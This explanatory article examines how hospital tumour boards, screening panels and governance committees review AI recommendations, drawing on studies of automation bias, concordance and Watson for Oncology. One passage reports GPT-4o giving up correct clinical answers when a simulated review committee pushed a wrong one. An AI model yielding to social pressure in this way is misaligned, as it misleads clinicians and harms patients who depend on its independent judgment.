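# How hospital teams and committees review AI recommendations

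## What counts as a forum for reviewing AI recommendations?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to flag suspicious areas on scans, score inpatients' risk of getting worse, and propose diagnoses and treatments. Any such output that points towards a clinical action is an AI recommendation. Often one clinician judges it alone, but several people review many recommendations together in meetings, panels and conversations. They may follow the recommendation, overrule it, or decide that the hospital should stop using the system.

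In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman has a routine screening mammogram. An AI system outlines a small area in her left breast and gives it a suspicion score of 40 out of 100. Two specialists read the images. The first wants to call her back for more tests, but the second thinks the area is normal tissue. The second reader asks a colleague at the next workstation for an opinion and still disagrees with the first reader. The image therefore goes to arbitration, a further review of images that someone has flagged or that readers dispute. In this hospital, a small panel arbitrates through a consensus discussion.

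If the panel calls her back and a biopsy finds cancer, her case goes to a tumour board, a regular meeting where specialists recommend treatment for individual patients (many hospitals call it a multidisciplinary team, or MDT, meeting). If the panel does not call her back and a cancer appears in the same spot a year later, staff may review the case at a morbidity and mortality conference, where a department looks back at deaths, complications and missed diagnoses. The hospital's AI governance committee reviews results for thousands of women to decide whether the system stays in use, so it may never discuss her case.

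### Formal and informal, case and tool

A forum is any occasion when two or more staff jointly judge an AI recommendation or an AI tool. A formal forum, such as a tumour board, has a set membership, a schedule or trigger, and a recorded decision. A chat with a colleague at the next workstation is an informal forum, with no fixed membership, agenda or required record.

Some cases are borderline. A ward round takes place every morning, but it counts as an informal forum because whoever is on shift attends and the notes usually record the plan for the patient without the reasoning behind it. Arbitration can fall outside the definition, because some screening services send the disputed image to one senior reader, and one person deciding alone is not a forum. Two readers who report separately and never confer are not a forum either.

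The other division is between case review and tool review. Case review means judging one AI recommendation for one patient. Tool review means judging whether a hospital should buy, switch on, change or withdraw an AI tool. Their conclusions can differ because a correct recommendation for the woman with the mammogram doesn't show that the tool is right often enough to keep, and an error in her case doesn't show that it isn't worth having.

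Some faults show up only across many patients. The University of Glasgow describes a retrospective study of 55,000 Scottish screening cases in which the performance of Mia, a commercial mammography AI, changed with the X-ray equipment and the software running on it. Mia needed local tuning before it performed as expected. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar problem with Google's mammography system. When researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the incoming data differed enough from the earlier data that they had to reset the threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. A panel reviewing a single mammogram would have had little chance of noticing either problem.

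Reviewing a tool therefore requires different evidence. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) advises hospital leaders to ask vendors for validation data and known failure modes, check accuracy in specific patient groups, and compare the tool's performance after installation with what the vendor reported.

Details vary between hospitals, but the main forums usually look like this:

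| Forum | Who attends | What triggers it | What it decides | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour board (formal, case review) | Surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists, specialist nurses | A new cancer diagnosis, or a change in a known cancer | Which treatment to recommend to one patient | A recommendation in the patient's notes |
| Screening arbitration (formal when a panel does it, case review) | A panel of readers, or one senior reader | A flag, or a disagreement between readers | Whether to call the patient back | A recall decision in the screening record |
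| Ward round or huddle (informal, case review) | Doctors and nurses on shift, sometimes a pharmacist | The daily routine, or an alert | What to do for the patient in the next hours | A plan in the notes, seldom the discussion |
| AI governance committee (formal, tool review) | Clinicians, managers, IT and data staff, safety and legal staff | A purchase request, an update, a reported problem or a scheduled check | Whether to approve, change or withdraw a tool | Minutes and a list of approved tools |
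| Morbidity and mortality conference (formal, case review after the event) | Clinicians and trainees of a department | A death, a complication or a missed diagnosis | What went wrong and what the department should change | Minutes or a list of actions, often confidential |

Most of these forums are older than medical AI. Hospital doctors met to review deaths and complications in the early twentieth century, and cancer specialists later began debating treatment at regular tumour board meetings. The AI governance committee closely resembles the pharmacy and therapeutics committee, which decides which drugs a hospital will stock.

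### Why one reviewer may not be enough

A clinician working alone can trust an AI system too much or too little. Trusting it so much that its output isn't checked enough is called automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* says that researchers first described this bias in aviation. Some of the starkest medical figures have since come from breast screening.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme to read 60 mammograms unaided.

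Six weeks later, the same readers reviewed the same 60 cases with a commercial AI system, which outlined any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the set. The system missed 14 cancers and wrongly flagged 14 normal mammograms. It scored the other 32 cases correctly, detecting 26 cancers and leaving 6 normal mammograms unmarked.

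Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, readers caught a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which covers the team's full July 2026 paper in *Radiology*, gives the same figures. Readers also looked around these images slightly less with AI, making 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 without it. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, calls the underlying habit of taking the absence of an alert as reassurance "AI omission trust."

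The false flags did less harm. On the 14 normal mammograms that the AI wrongly marked, median specificity (the share of healthy women whom a reader correctly does not recall) rose from 21% to 39%. This rise and the loss of sensitivity both point to readers recalling fewer women. Every reader did the unaided round first, so part of the lost sensitivity may come from a general reluctance to recall in the second round. The AI was also wrong in 28 of 60 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports the researchers' further cautions that they tested one vendor's software and that the readers had little experience of using AI. The 39% is a poor guide to ordinary clinics, but the direction of the effect has support elsewhere.

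*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. Forming a view before seeing the AI's advice may not protect radiologists much. In a study covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it at the start, and in 33.9% when they saw it after their own first reading.

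None of this means AI makes readers worse overall. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* points out that, a week after the eye-tracking paper, *Radiology* published a study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists.

Trusting the AI too little can also lead to errors. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 endoscopists on videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of decisions, the AI was right but the endoscopist still settled on the wrong diagnosis. Some could explain their choice only by saying that the AI's answer "did not feel right". In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians whose first diagnosis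 differed from the AI's rejected its recommendation 104 times, and their final diagnosis was correct in only 33 of those cases. An override, a decision not to follow the AI, is therefore weak evidence of careful checking.

A second person might catch either kind of mistake by asking a colleague who trusts the AI to look again, or one who dismisses it to give a reason. Hospitals already rely on this kind of check. One doctor interviewed for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* described a two-step review of findings, by an assistant and a senior physician, as a safeguard against depending completely on AI.

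### Four ways a review can end

A reviewer can accept or reject an AI recommendation, and the recommendation can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured all four with 68 health workers, most of them nurses, who judged AI advice on fictional patients. The endoscopy results can be sorted the same way if a final diagnosis that matches the AI's counts as acceptance.

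| Outcome | Choudhury and colleagues | Roser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation accepted | 568 | 715 |
| Right recommendation rejected | 112 | 165 |
| Wrong recommendation accepted | 374 | 99 |
| Wrong recommendation rejected | 374 | 55 |
| All decisions | 1,428 | 1,034 |

The health workers accepted exactly half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 16% of the right ones. On average they reported less trust in the wrong advice, but they often accepted it anyway. The researchers had deliberately made just over half of the recommendations wrong, so the totals are weak evidence of error rates in practice.

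The endoscopy column also needs to be read carefully because acceptance can mean either that the AI persuaded the endoscopist or that both made the same mistake. In 79 of the 99 decisions where the AI's recommendation and the endoscopist's diagnosis were both wrong, the endoscopist had also been wrong without the AI. In only 20 did the endoscopist switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

A forum rarely knows which of the four outcomes it has produced, because at the time its members can see only whether they agreed with the AI. Concordance, the share of cases in which the AI and the human team recommend the same thing, counts accepted recommendations whether they were right or wrong, and only a biopsy, an operation or years of follow-up can show which they were. A forum can also refine a recommendation instead of accepting or rejecting it as it stands. *Unlocking the Full Potential of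 Health Care Teams* (Hsu, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) argues that professionals must be free to do any of the three, and that a recommendation should open a discussion.

### Why a group can make the same mistake

Adding people helps most when they make different mistakes, as the mammogram figures roughly illustrate. If two unaided readers each miss 29% of a certain kind of cancer, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same cancer about 8% of the time. If the AI doesn't flag these cancers and each reader misses 61%, unrelated misses would leave 37% undetected. But if the missing flag leads both readers to overlook the same cancers, the second reader adds nothing and the figure stays at 61%. Real readers fall somewhere in between, since some cancers are hard for anyone to see.

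*Automation bias and errors* (2000), a cockpit simulation study, found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss a problem that the automated equipment had failed to report. Training about automation bias reduced the errors people made by following wrong automated advice, but did not reduce these omissions. A cockpit simulation differs greatly from a hospital, but the omissions closely resemble a reader's failure to find a cancer that the AI left unmarked.

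Another weakness of screening arbitration is that an image reaches the panel only after a flag or a disagreement. When the AI marks nothing and both readers see nothing, the panel does not review the image, so the error that did the most damage in the eye-tracking study may never reach a forum for case review. Tool review is more likely to find it. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of images representative of its own patients.

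Groups can also give AI recommendations too little weight. DOTmed reports that in a Swedish screening trial, radiologists called back 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist.

A group's mistake can also spread to a chatbot. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) simulated disagreement with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 216 cases that it had first answered correctly. The model abandoned its correct answer in 1.4% of cases when one physician proposed a specific wrong answer, and in 24.1% when the same wrong answer came from a review committee. A chatbot's agreement after a team has challenged its answer is therefore not independent confirmation of the team's view.

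## What happens when a tumour board sees an AI recommendation?

Suppose a biopsy finds cancer in the 58-year-old woman with the disputed mammogram, and her surgeon refers her to the breast tumour board. Such boards often meet weekly, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence on Tumor Boards*. Before the meeting, someone fills in a registration form with her diagnosis, scan and pathology reports, other illnesses, earlier treatment and the surgeon's question for the board. At the meeting, a clinician presents the case, and the radiologist and pathologist review the images and tissue samples. The surgeons and oncologists then propose a treatment or ask for another test. When they agree, someone records the recommendation, and her own doctor discusses it with her.

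*Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device* (Dhiman, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes tumour boards that have only a few minutes per patient and records with missing results, and whose members contribute less as a long meeting goes on.

### Where AI output can enter

AI can help a tumour board prepare by summarising a long record or listing tests still to be done. Members can also see an AI treatment recommendation before they discuss the patient, during the discussion, or only after they have decided.

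Dhiman and colleagues built a system for use during the meeting. It transcribes the conversation, looks up matching passages in English breast cancer guidelines and proposes treatments. So far they have tested it only on simulated meetings, where its proposals included 32% of the interventions that the board chose, compared with 14% for a commercial model.

The timing of the AI recommendation affects what a study can show. Reading it first may shape the members' whole discussion, whereas members who see it last have already committed themselves to an answer.

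### The Mainz board, which decided first

In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) showed AI output to a working tumour board at the university hospital in Mainz, Germany. They used two large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots: gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b. Both were small enough to run on an ordinary notebook computer, so patient data never left the hospital.

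Seventeen patients with head and neck cancer took part. Before each meeting, the researchers gave both models the information from the patient's registration form and asked for a recommendation based on German guidelines. They did not supply the guidelines, so the models had to rely on what their training had covered. The board, usually 11 or 12 specialists, did not know in advance which cases the models had processed. It discussed each patient as usual and reached a decision before the researchers presented the two AI recommendations.

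The ethics committee required this order because it did not want AI to be the main influence on the board's decision. It also allowed the board to amend a decision only if a model's output revealed something the members had overlooked or misjudged.

The tool changed the decision in one of 17 cases (6%). The 95% confidence interval is 0 to 29%, so the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to more than a quarter of decisions.

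In the case that changed, a CT scan to find out how far the cancer had spread had shown another finding that nobody had followed up. Gemma-3-12b's output flagged this, and the board added a follow-up examination to its recommendation. The addition could matter a great deal to the patient, but it filled a gap in the paperwork rather than offering a better way to treat the cancer. A doctor in Mainz already checks every registration for completeness before the meeting, and Buhr and colleagues suggest that the models could help with this. The study had no comparison in which a colleague reread the file for a few minutes without AI, so it can't show whether someone would have noticed the finding anyway.

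Board members also rated the AI recommendations in anonymous questionnaires. They gave gemma-3-12b a median of 5 out of 6 for medical adequacy and gpt-oss-20b a median of 4. In 27% of ratings for gemma-3-12b (25 of 93) and 17% for gpt-oss-20b (14 of 83), they marked the recommendation as potentially hazardous, meaning that following it could harm the patient. These are shares of ratings, not of patients, because several members rated the same output and some skipped cases.

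The lower hazard figure for gpt-oss-20b may partly reflect how little treatment it proposed. In 7 of the 17 cases, it gave no clear treatment recommendation and suggested more tests. For five patients, it called for a PET-CT, a whole-body scan that can show active tumour, before giving further advice, and it mentioned the scan for eight others. The board recommended a PET-CT for one patient.

Buhr and colleagues sorted the members' comments about hazards into four kinds of error:

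| Kind of error | Example | Patients, gemma-3-12b | Patients, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Advising treatment after surgery for a patient without the risk factors that call for it, or leaving it out for a patient who had them | 4 | 4 |
| Misread case | Taking a biopsy for an operation that had left some tumour behind | 3 | 1 |
| Faulty reasoning | Justifying radiotherapy only by the result of surgery, when the tumour's stage already required it | 2 | 1 |
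| Wrong or invented terms | "Pulmocarcinoma", which is not a medical word | 0 | 1 |

Some outputs also did not account for radiotherapy the patient had already received, although the file mentioned it. Specialists can spot such mistakes easily, but they have to read the text first. The board's own recommendations had a median length of 20 words, compared with 105 for gpt-oss-20b and 256 for gemma-3-12b, although the prompt set a limit of 100 words. Presenting and discussing the two outputs took a few minutes per case, about as long as many boards spend on each patient.

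In about 30% of the ratings of gemma-3-12b and 23% of those of gpt-oss-20b, the rater thought the output could improve the board's decision, yet the board changed its decision in only one of 17 cases. The ethics committee's strict condition may explain some of that gap. Buhr and colleagues suggest that doctors may also find it harder to move away from a decision once they have made it. But they see an advantage in having the board decide before it sees the AI output, because it then can't rely on the AI to reach its answer. One change is too few to tell whether the board was right to keep its other decisions or was reluctant to reopen the discussion. Buhr and colleagues calculate that a follow-up study would need 240 patients to detect an improvement in the board's recommendations.

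### The Split board, which never saw the output

Larger models might have given the Mainz board more useful recommendations. In *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making*, Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues (2026) tested two of the strongest models available when they collected their data, OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking and the Chinese model DeepSeek-v3-r1. But they did not show the results to a board.

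The researchers took 100 lung cancer cases from the tumour board at the University Hospital of Split, in Croatia. For each one they removed the patient's identity and the board's conclusion, then sent the rest of the file to both models. The files were the board's real documents, with some results missing or out of order, and in 38 cases doctors were still working out the stage of the cancer.

Two lung oncologists from hospitals in Mostar and Osijek graded the board's decisions and the models' recommendations from 1 to 5. The board had discussed 50 of the cases before it heard about the study. It discussed the other 50 knowing that someone would compare its decisions with AI output.

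| Average grade out of 5 | Board unaware of the comparison | Board aware of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 4.90 | 4.79 |
| DeepSeek-v3-r1 | 4.56 | 4.54 |
| Tumour board | 4.14 | 4.34 |

GPT-5-Thinking scored higher than the board in both sets, while DeepSeek-v3-r1 scored clearly higher only in the first. The board's grade was a little higher when it knew about the comparison, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (P = 0.13), and the two sets contained different patients. The study found no effect of being watched, although it could have missed a small one.

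The models' scores are less comparable with the board's than they look. A model's score is the average of three grades, for its advice on further scans, further pathology tests and treatment, while the board received one overall grade. In the second set, GPT-5-Thinking averaged 4.46 for treatment, not far above the board's overall 4.34, and its almost perfect grades for advice on scans and pathology tests raised its average to 4.79.

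The graders could probably tell which text came from the board. Viculin and colleagues removed the labels, but they had told the models to write under standard headings, and GPT-5-Thinking produced about 1,400 tokens (words or parts of words) per case. If the Split board's decisions were about as short as the Mainz board's 20 words, they would have been easy to distinguish from the models' text. The grading form also had a separate entry for the board's overall grade, which seems hard to fill in without knowing which decision was the board's.

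Longer text may also have earned better grades. The graders judged completeness, among other things, and Viculin and colleagues accept that a "full checklist" answer may score well. A model that lists every sensible test will look more thorough than a board that leaves one out because everyone in the room knows it is already booked, or because the result wouldn't change the treatment.

Before they conferred, the two graders also gave the board's decisions the same grade in only 30.7% of cases, and their average grades were 4.26 and 3.30. That gap is larger than the gap between the board and GPT-5-Thinking in either set. The paper describes the final board grades both as a consensus reached through discussion and as an average of the two graders' marks, but the average of 4.26 and 3.30 is 3.78, well below either published figure for the board.

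High average grades can also hide dangerous advice. GPT-5-Thinking received a grade of 2 or less for treatment or usefulness in 3 of the 100 cases, and DeepSeek-v3-r1 in 16. One output recommended an immunotherapy drug for a patient with a bulging aorta and a blood clot, without discussing the risk to the blood vessels. Others proposed aggressive treatment when the cancer's stage was uncertain, without first advising a test to determine it. The researchers published no matching count of poor decisions by the board.

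Even if GPT-5-Thinking's recommendations were better, the Split study can't show that the board would have made better decisions with them, because members might have ignored good advice or accepted bad advice. Viculin and colleagues say they cannot answer this question from their data.

### Why agreement with the board does not show benefit

Many other studies run an AI system alongside a board, or on the board's past cases, but report concordance instead of grades. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies with 23,158 patients and found that concordance with boards, guidelines or usual practice ranged from 23.2% to 99%. An earlier review, *Artificial intelligence in multidisciplinary tumor boards enhancing decision making and clinical outcomes* (2025), gives 70% to 90%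 as the common range.

Studies of recent language models report different levels of agreement with tumour boards. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* covers a study of 106 patients in Hyderabad, India, in which ChatGPT agreed fully with the board on 54.7% of the main questions, partly on 33% and not at all on 12.3%. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (2026) compared two Google models with a board's decisions on 300 patients in Ankara. Gemini 2.5 chose the same type of treatment as the board in 85.0% of cases, and the medical model MedGemma did so in 70.3% or 73.5%, depending on a setting that controls how much its answers vary. But the researchers gave Gemini the full text of a treatment guideline and gave MedGemma no guideline text, so the gap is weak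 evidence of which model is better.

Much of the variation in reported agreement comes from what researchers count as agreement. Among 17 patients in Mainz, gemma-3-12b matched the board on whether to aim for a cure in 94% of cases, but put the same treatment first in only 35%.

A more serious problem is that using concordance as the measure assumes the board's decision is right. Suppose a board chooses the best treatment for 80 of 100 patients and a worse one for the other 20, and the hospital tries two AI tools on the same cases. Each tool agrees with 75 of the board's 80 good decisions and proposes something worse in the other 5. Tool A also repeats all 20 of the board's poor decisions. Tool B repeats 5 of them and proposes the best treatment for the other 15 patients.

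| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance with the board | 95% | 80% |
| Patients for whom the tool proposes the best treatment | 75 | 90 |
| Poor board decisions that the tool could correct | 0 | 15 |
| Patients who get the best treatment if the board accepts only the good suggestions | 80 | 95 |
| Patients who get the best treatment if the board accepts only the bad suggestions | 75 | 75 |

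An AI tool can help a tumour board choose better treatments only when its recommendation differs from the board's own choice. Suppose Tool A always matches the board's choices and Tool B sometimes differs. A concordance study would rank Tool A higher, although Tool A can't improve any decision. Whether Tool B helps depends on which of its suggestions the board accepts, and a study that never shows the board any output can't measure that.

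Real cases are harder to score than this example because a patient may have several reasonable options, with no established correct answer. Boards also vary in quality, and high concordance with a disorganised board would not show that a tool is good. *Digital decision support for structural improvement of melanoma tumor boards* cites a 2019 analysis in which five-year survival was 15.6% higher with well-organised boards than with no board, and almost 20% lower with disorganised ones.

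The cases in which the AI and the board differ are the ones worth examining, ideally by someone who doesn't know which recommendation came from the AI. In the Hyderabad study, when the two partly agreed, assessors preferred the AI's recommendation more often than the board's (19.8% of all cases against 13.2%).

### Watson for Oncology and the 13.6% figure

Tumour boards were looking at AI treatment recommendations years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The best-known system was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which accounts for 26 of the 59 studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed. It marked treatments green for "recommended", amber for "for consideration" and red for "not recommended". IBM publicised the millions of pages of medical text that Watson had processed, but *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine* points out that its recommendations came from doctors at Memorial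 Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, who had taught it how to treat particular kinds of patient.

New York practice did not always suit other hospitals. Concordance in the Watson studies ranged from 23.2% to 95.8%, and Wu and colleagues found that it tended to be lower where patients couldn't get the drugs that Watson recommended. It could also fall when local doctors adopted newer treatments. In a South Korean study of colorectal cancer, concordance for patients whose disease had spread was 64.2% until the health system began paying for newer biological drugs. Doctors switched to those drugs while Watson kept recommending older chemotherapy, and concordance dropped to 20.3%.

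Manipal Hospitals in India, which had adopted Watson, ran some of the most widely quoted studies. In one, covered by The Hospitalist, researchers compared Watson's 2016 recommendations for 638 breast cancer patients with decisions that Manipal's tumour board had made over the previous three years. The board then reconsidered the cases where its decision differed from Watson's recommendation. IBM reported 73% concordance with the original decisions and 90% in the final study.

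The second figure was almost bound to be higher, because the board reconsidered only the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, so concordance could not fall. OncLive's *IBM's Watson achieves high concordance in tumor board test* reports that the board changed its decision in 63% of these cases. The second review was blinded, so Watson's advice presumably does not explain the new decisions. Treatment standards may have changed since the original meetings, or the board may have reached a different view on another day.

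That matters for the claim that made Watson look most useful to tumour boards, that clinicians changed 13.6% of 1,000 decisions after seeing its advice. The claim comes from a conference abstract, *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2019), which covered patients with breast, lung or colorectal cancer whom Manipal's board discussed between 2016 and 2018. As in Mainz, the board decided first. It then saw Watson's recommendation with the supporting evidence, and changed its decision in 136 cases. Members said Watson had supplied recent evidence for a newer treatment in 55% of these, a better personalised alternative in 30%, and new insights from patient data and clinical experience in 15%.

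Somashekhar and colleagues call the 13.6% an "incremental advantage", but it measures only how often the board changed its decisions. The board itself gave the reasons for the changes, and the abstract mentions no patient outcomes or independent check on whether the new decisions were better. The study also had no comparison group of cases that the board reviewed again without Watson's advice, although Manipal's earlier study had shown that board members could change their minds on a second look.

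The abstract reports 92% concordance, which means disagreement in about 80 cases, but the board changed 136 decisions. The abstract doesn't explain the difference. The researchers may have measured concordance after the changes, or the board may sometimes have swapped one treatment that Watson accepted for another.

It is also unclear who paid for the study. The abstract gives the funding only as "Other" and lists "Retired IBM Research" among the affiliations. IBM did help to spread the result. Fierce Healthcare's *IBM Watson Health touts recent studies* covered the company's publicity around the conference. Later that year, an IBM Watson Health executive repeated the figure in Chief Healthcare Executive's *The Role of AI with Tumor Boards* (2019). He called the study a retrospective review, although it was prospective according to the abstract's title. In 2020 the trade association COCIR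 published a summary, *AI in Clinical Decision Making*, and named IBM Watson Health as its source. All of these report the same 1,000 cases, so they add no independent support. Wu and colleagues excluded conference abstracts without detailed data, and their review includes Manipal's 638-patient study but not this one.

The Manipal and Mainz results don't contradict each other, since Manipal's 13.6% lies well within the Mainz confidence interval of 0 to 29%. But the boards worked under different rules. In Mainz, members could amend a decision only to correct an oversight, whereas many of the changes at Manipal switched to treatments that the board found newer or better suited to the patient.

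### Has a board's use of AI improved patients' outcomes?

Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigned patients to a tumour board with or without AI and compared survival, complications or quality of life. In July 2026, Wu and colleagues were still calling for larger prospective studies of what these systems do for patients.

Some Watson studies measured survival. In one study of stomach cancer, patients whose treatment matched Watson's recommendation lived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. In two studies of colorectal cancer, patients whose treatment matched also lived longer. But the researchers were comparing patients who had received different treatments, not boards with and without Watson. In one of the colorectal studies, patients with advanced cancer were less likely to have treatment that matched and also had shorter survival,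 so Wu and colleagues warn that cancer stage may explain some of the link.

Better evidence that a tool can change a board's behaviour comes from OncoDoc2, an older system that follows written guideline rules step by step. When French breast cancer boards began using it, the share of their decisions that followed guidelines rose from 79.2% to 93.4%, according to Wu and colleagues. Another review, *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, gives the starting figure as 72.9%. Following guidelines more often should help many patients, but the studies measured what the boards decided, not how patients fared.

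The closest thing to an outcome trial is *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board* (2026), a study of 728 patients at four regional cancer hospitals by Ivashchuk and Hovornyan, two researchers in Chernivtsi, Ukraine. It compared a board working alone with a board working alongside an AI system. Other patients' plans came from the AI alone or from a non-specialist doctor using it. When the board worked alongside the AI, each produced a recommendation, and the board met again if the two disagreed.

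Six months later, doctors had changed the treatment plan for 51 of 203 patients (25.1%) in the board-only group and 20 of 129 (15.5%) in the combined group. Fewer changes could mean the first plan was better, but they are a weak measure of patients' health, because a good doctor changes a plan when new results arrive, and a bad plan that nobody revisits counts as a success. Some of the benefit could also have come from the extra meeting held whenever the board and the AI disagreed, which a second human opinion might also have prompted.

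Ivashchuk and Hovornyan also don't explain how they divided patients between the groups, so one group may have had healthier patients or simpler cases. They included only people aged 20 to 60 with newly found cancer and no other serious illness, who are unlike most patients at a tumour board. Their main result is that changes to diagnosis and treatment fell from 28.08% to 14.73%, but the second figure conflicts with their other counts. It represents 19 patients, which is too few to cover everyone with a change to either one, since 20 had a new treatment plan, and too many to cover only those with a change to both, since 16 had a new diagnosis. The preparation and decision times for the combined group add up to 31.8 minutes, but the reported total is 29.2. The AI system relies on GPT-5.1, which did not exist when the researchers began collecting cases in January 2023. They don't explain which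 model produced the recommendations for the earlier patients, or whether those patients' boards saw any AI output at the time.

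## Do radiologists' review panels correct an AI or dismiss what it got right?

A tumour board seldom learns whether the treatment it rejected would have worked better. A screening panel can find out more, because a woman whose mammogram it passes as normal either develops breast cancer over the next few years or doesn't. Few researchers have waited long enough to count the AI flags that a panel was right to dismiss and the ones it should have followed.

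### Double reading, and where the AI joins in

Outside the United States, most breast screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. In four of the five NHS services covered by *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion. Three of the five arbitrated only when the readers disagreed, and the other two arbitrated every proposed recall. Arbiters usually have the readers' notes and the woman's earlier mammograms.

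An AI system can join this process as a second reader, replacing one of the two humans. It can also be a third reader alongside both of them, so that a flag from any of the three sends the image to arbitration. Or it can be an additional reader, used after the humans have reached their decision, with colleagues then reviewing the images that only the AI flagged.

Programmes that use AI in these ways usually hide its output from the first human readers to protect them from automation bias. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) tested what happens when readers can see that output. Three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and six weeks later with its marks and scores visible. Each time, two of the three discussed every image that either of them had flagged.

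With AI, the pairs recalled 284 of the 379 women with cancer, down from 307 without it. The whole drop arose before the pairs' discussions, because readers who could see the AI's output flagged 23 fewer cancers, while the number of flagged cancers dismissed in discussion was 11 in each round. But with AI, the share of healthy women whom the pairs correctly did not recall rose from 67% to 86%.

### ScreenTrustCAD: 10 cancers per 1,000 AI flags

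ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish trial whose recall rates appeared earlier, ran at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm from April 2021 to June 2022. The trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), used a commercial system from the Korean company Lunit as a third reader alongside two radiologists, who read the images without seeing each other's assessments or the AI's. If any of the three flagged an image, two radiologists held a consensus discussion with the AI's scores and outlines in front of them. They were whichever two were available, not necessarily the two who had read the image.

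In the main result, one radiologist plus AI would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. The radiologist and AI flagged 21% more images but led to 4% fewer recalls, because the discussion removed so many of the extra flags.

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues then analyzed data from 54,991 women to compare how the panel had treated flags from different sources (*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, 2025). Positive predictive value (PPV) here means the share of recalled women who turned out to have cancer.

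| Who flagged the image | Images | Recalled | Cancers found (PPV) | Cancers found per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) | 97 |
| Both radiologists and the AI | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) | 283 |

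The images add up to the published total of 5,489. The recalls add up to 1,353, which is five more than the published total, but the difference is too small to matter.

Out of 1,000 images that only one radiologist flags, this panel would recall about 142 women and find 5 cancers, compared with about 46 recalls and 10 cancers out of 1,000 that only the AI flags. That is about 29 recalls for each cancer found when the flag came from one radiologist, and between four and five when it came from the AI.

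We can't tell from these figures whether the panel dismissed correct AI flags. PPV covers only the women the panel recalled. The panel dismissed the other 1,800 AI-only flags, and nobody took biopsies from those women. The PPV would be 22% whether none of them had cancer or 30 did. A panel that recalls only the most suspicious images will tend to have a high PPV, however many cancers it misses.

The panel's unequal treatment cannot be justified on the grounds that the AI's flags were a poorer source of cancers than single radiologists' flags. If the panel had recalled women on AI-only flags as readily as on a single radiologist's, it would have recalled about 267 instead of 86. Even if none of the extra 181 women had cancer, the PPV would have been 7%, about double the figure for single radiologists. But in that case the extra recalls would only have done harm, so the panel may have been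 about right with the AI's flags and too ready to recall women flagged by colleagues.

Only follow-up of the dismissed women can settle this. In the 2023 paper, the team promised a 23-month follow-up to count interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* still described that analysis as future work in 2025, and the team doesn't appear to have published it since, although the 23 months ended in May 2024. Lunit helped fund the trial and had paid speaker fees to one of the investigators.

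### What became of the women whom panels dismissed

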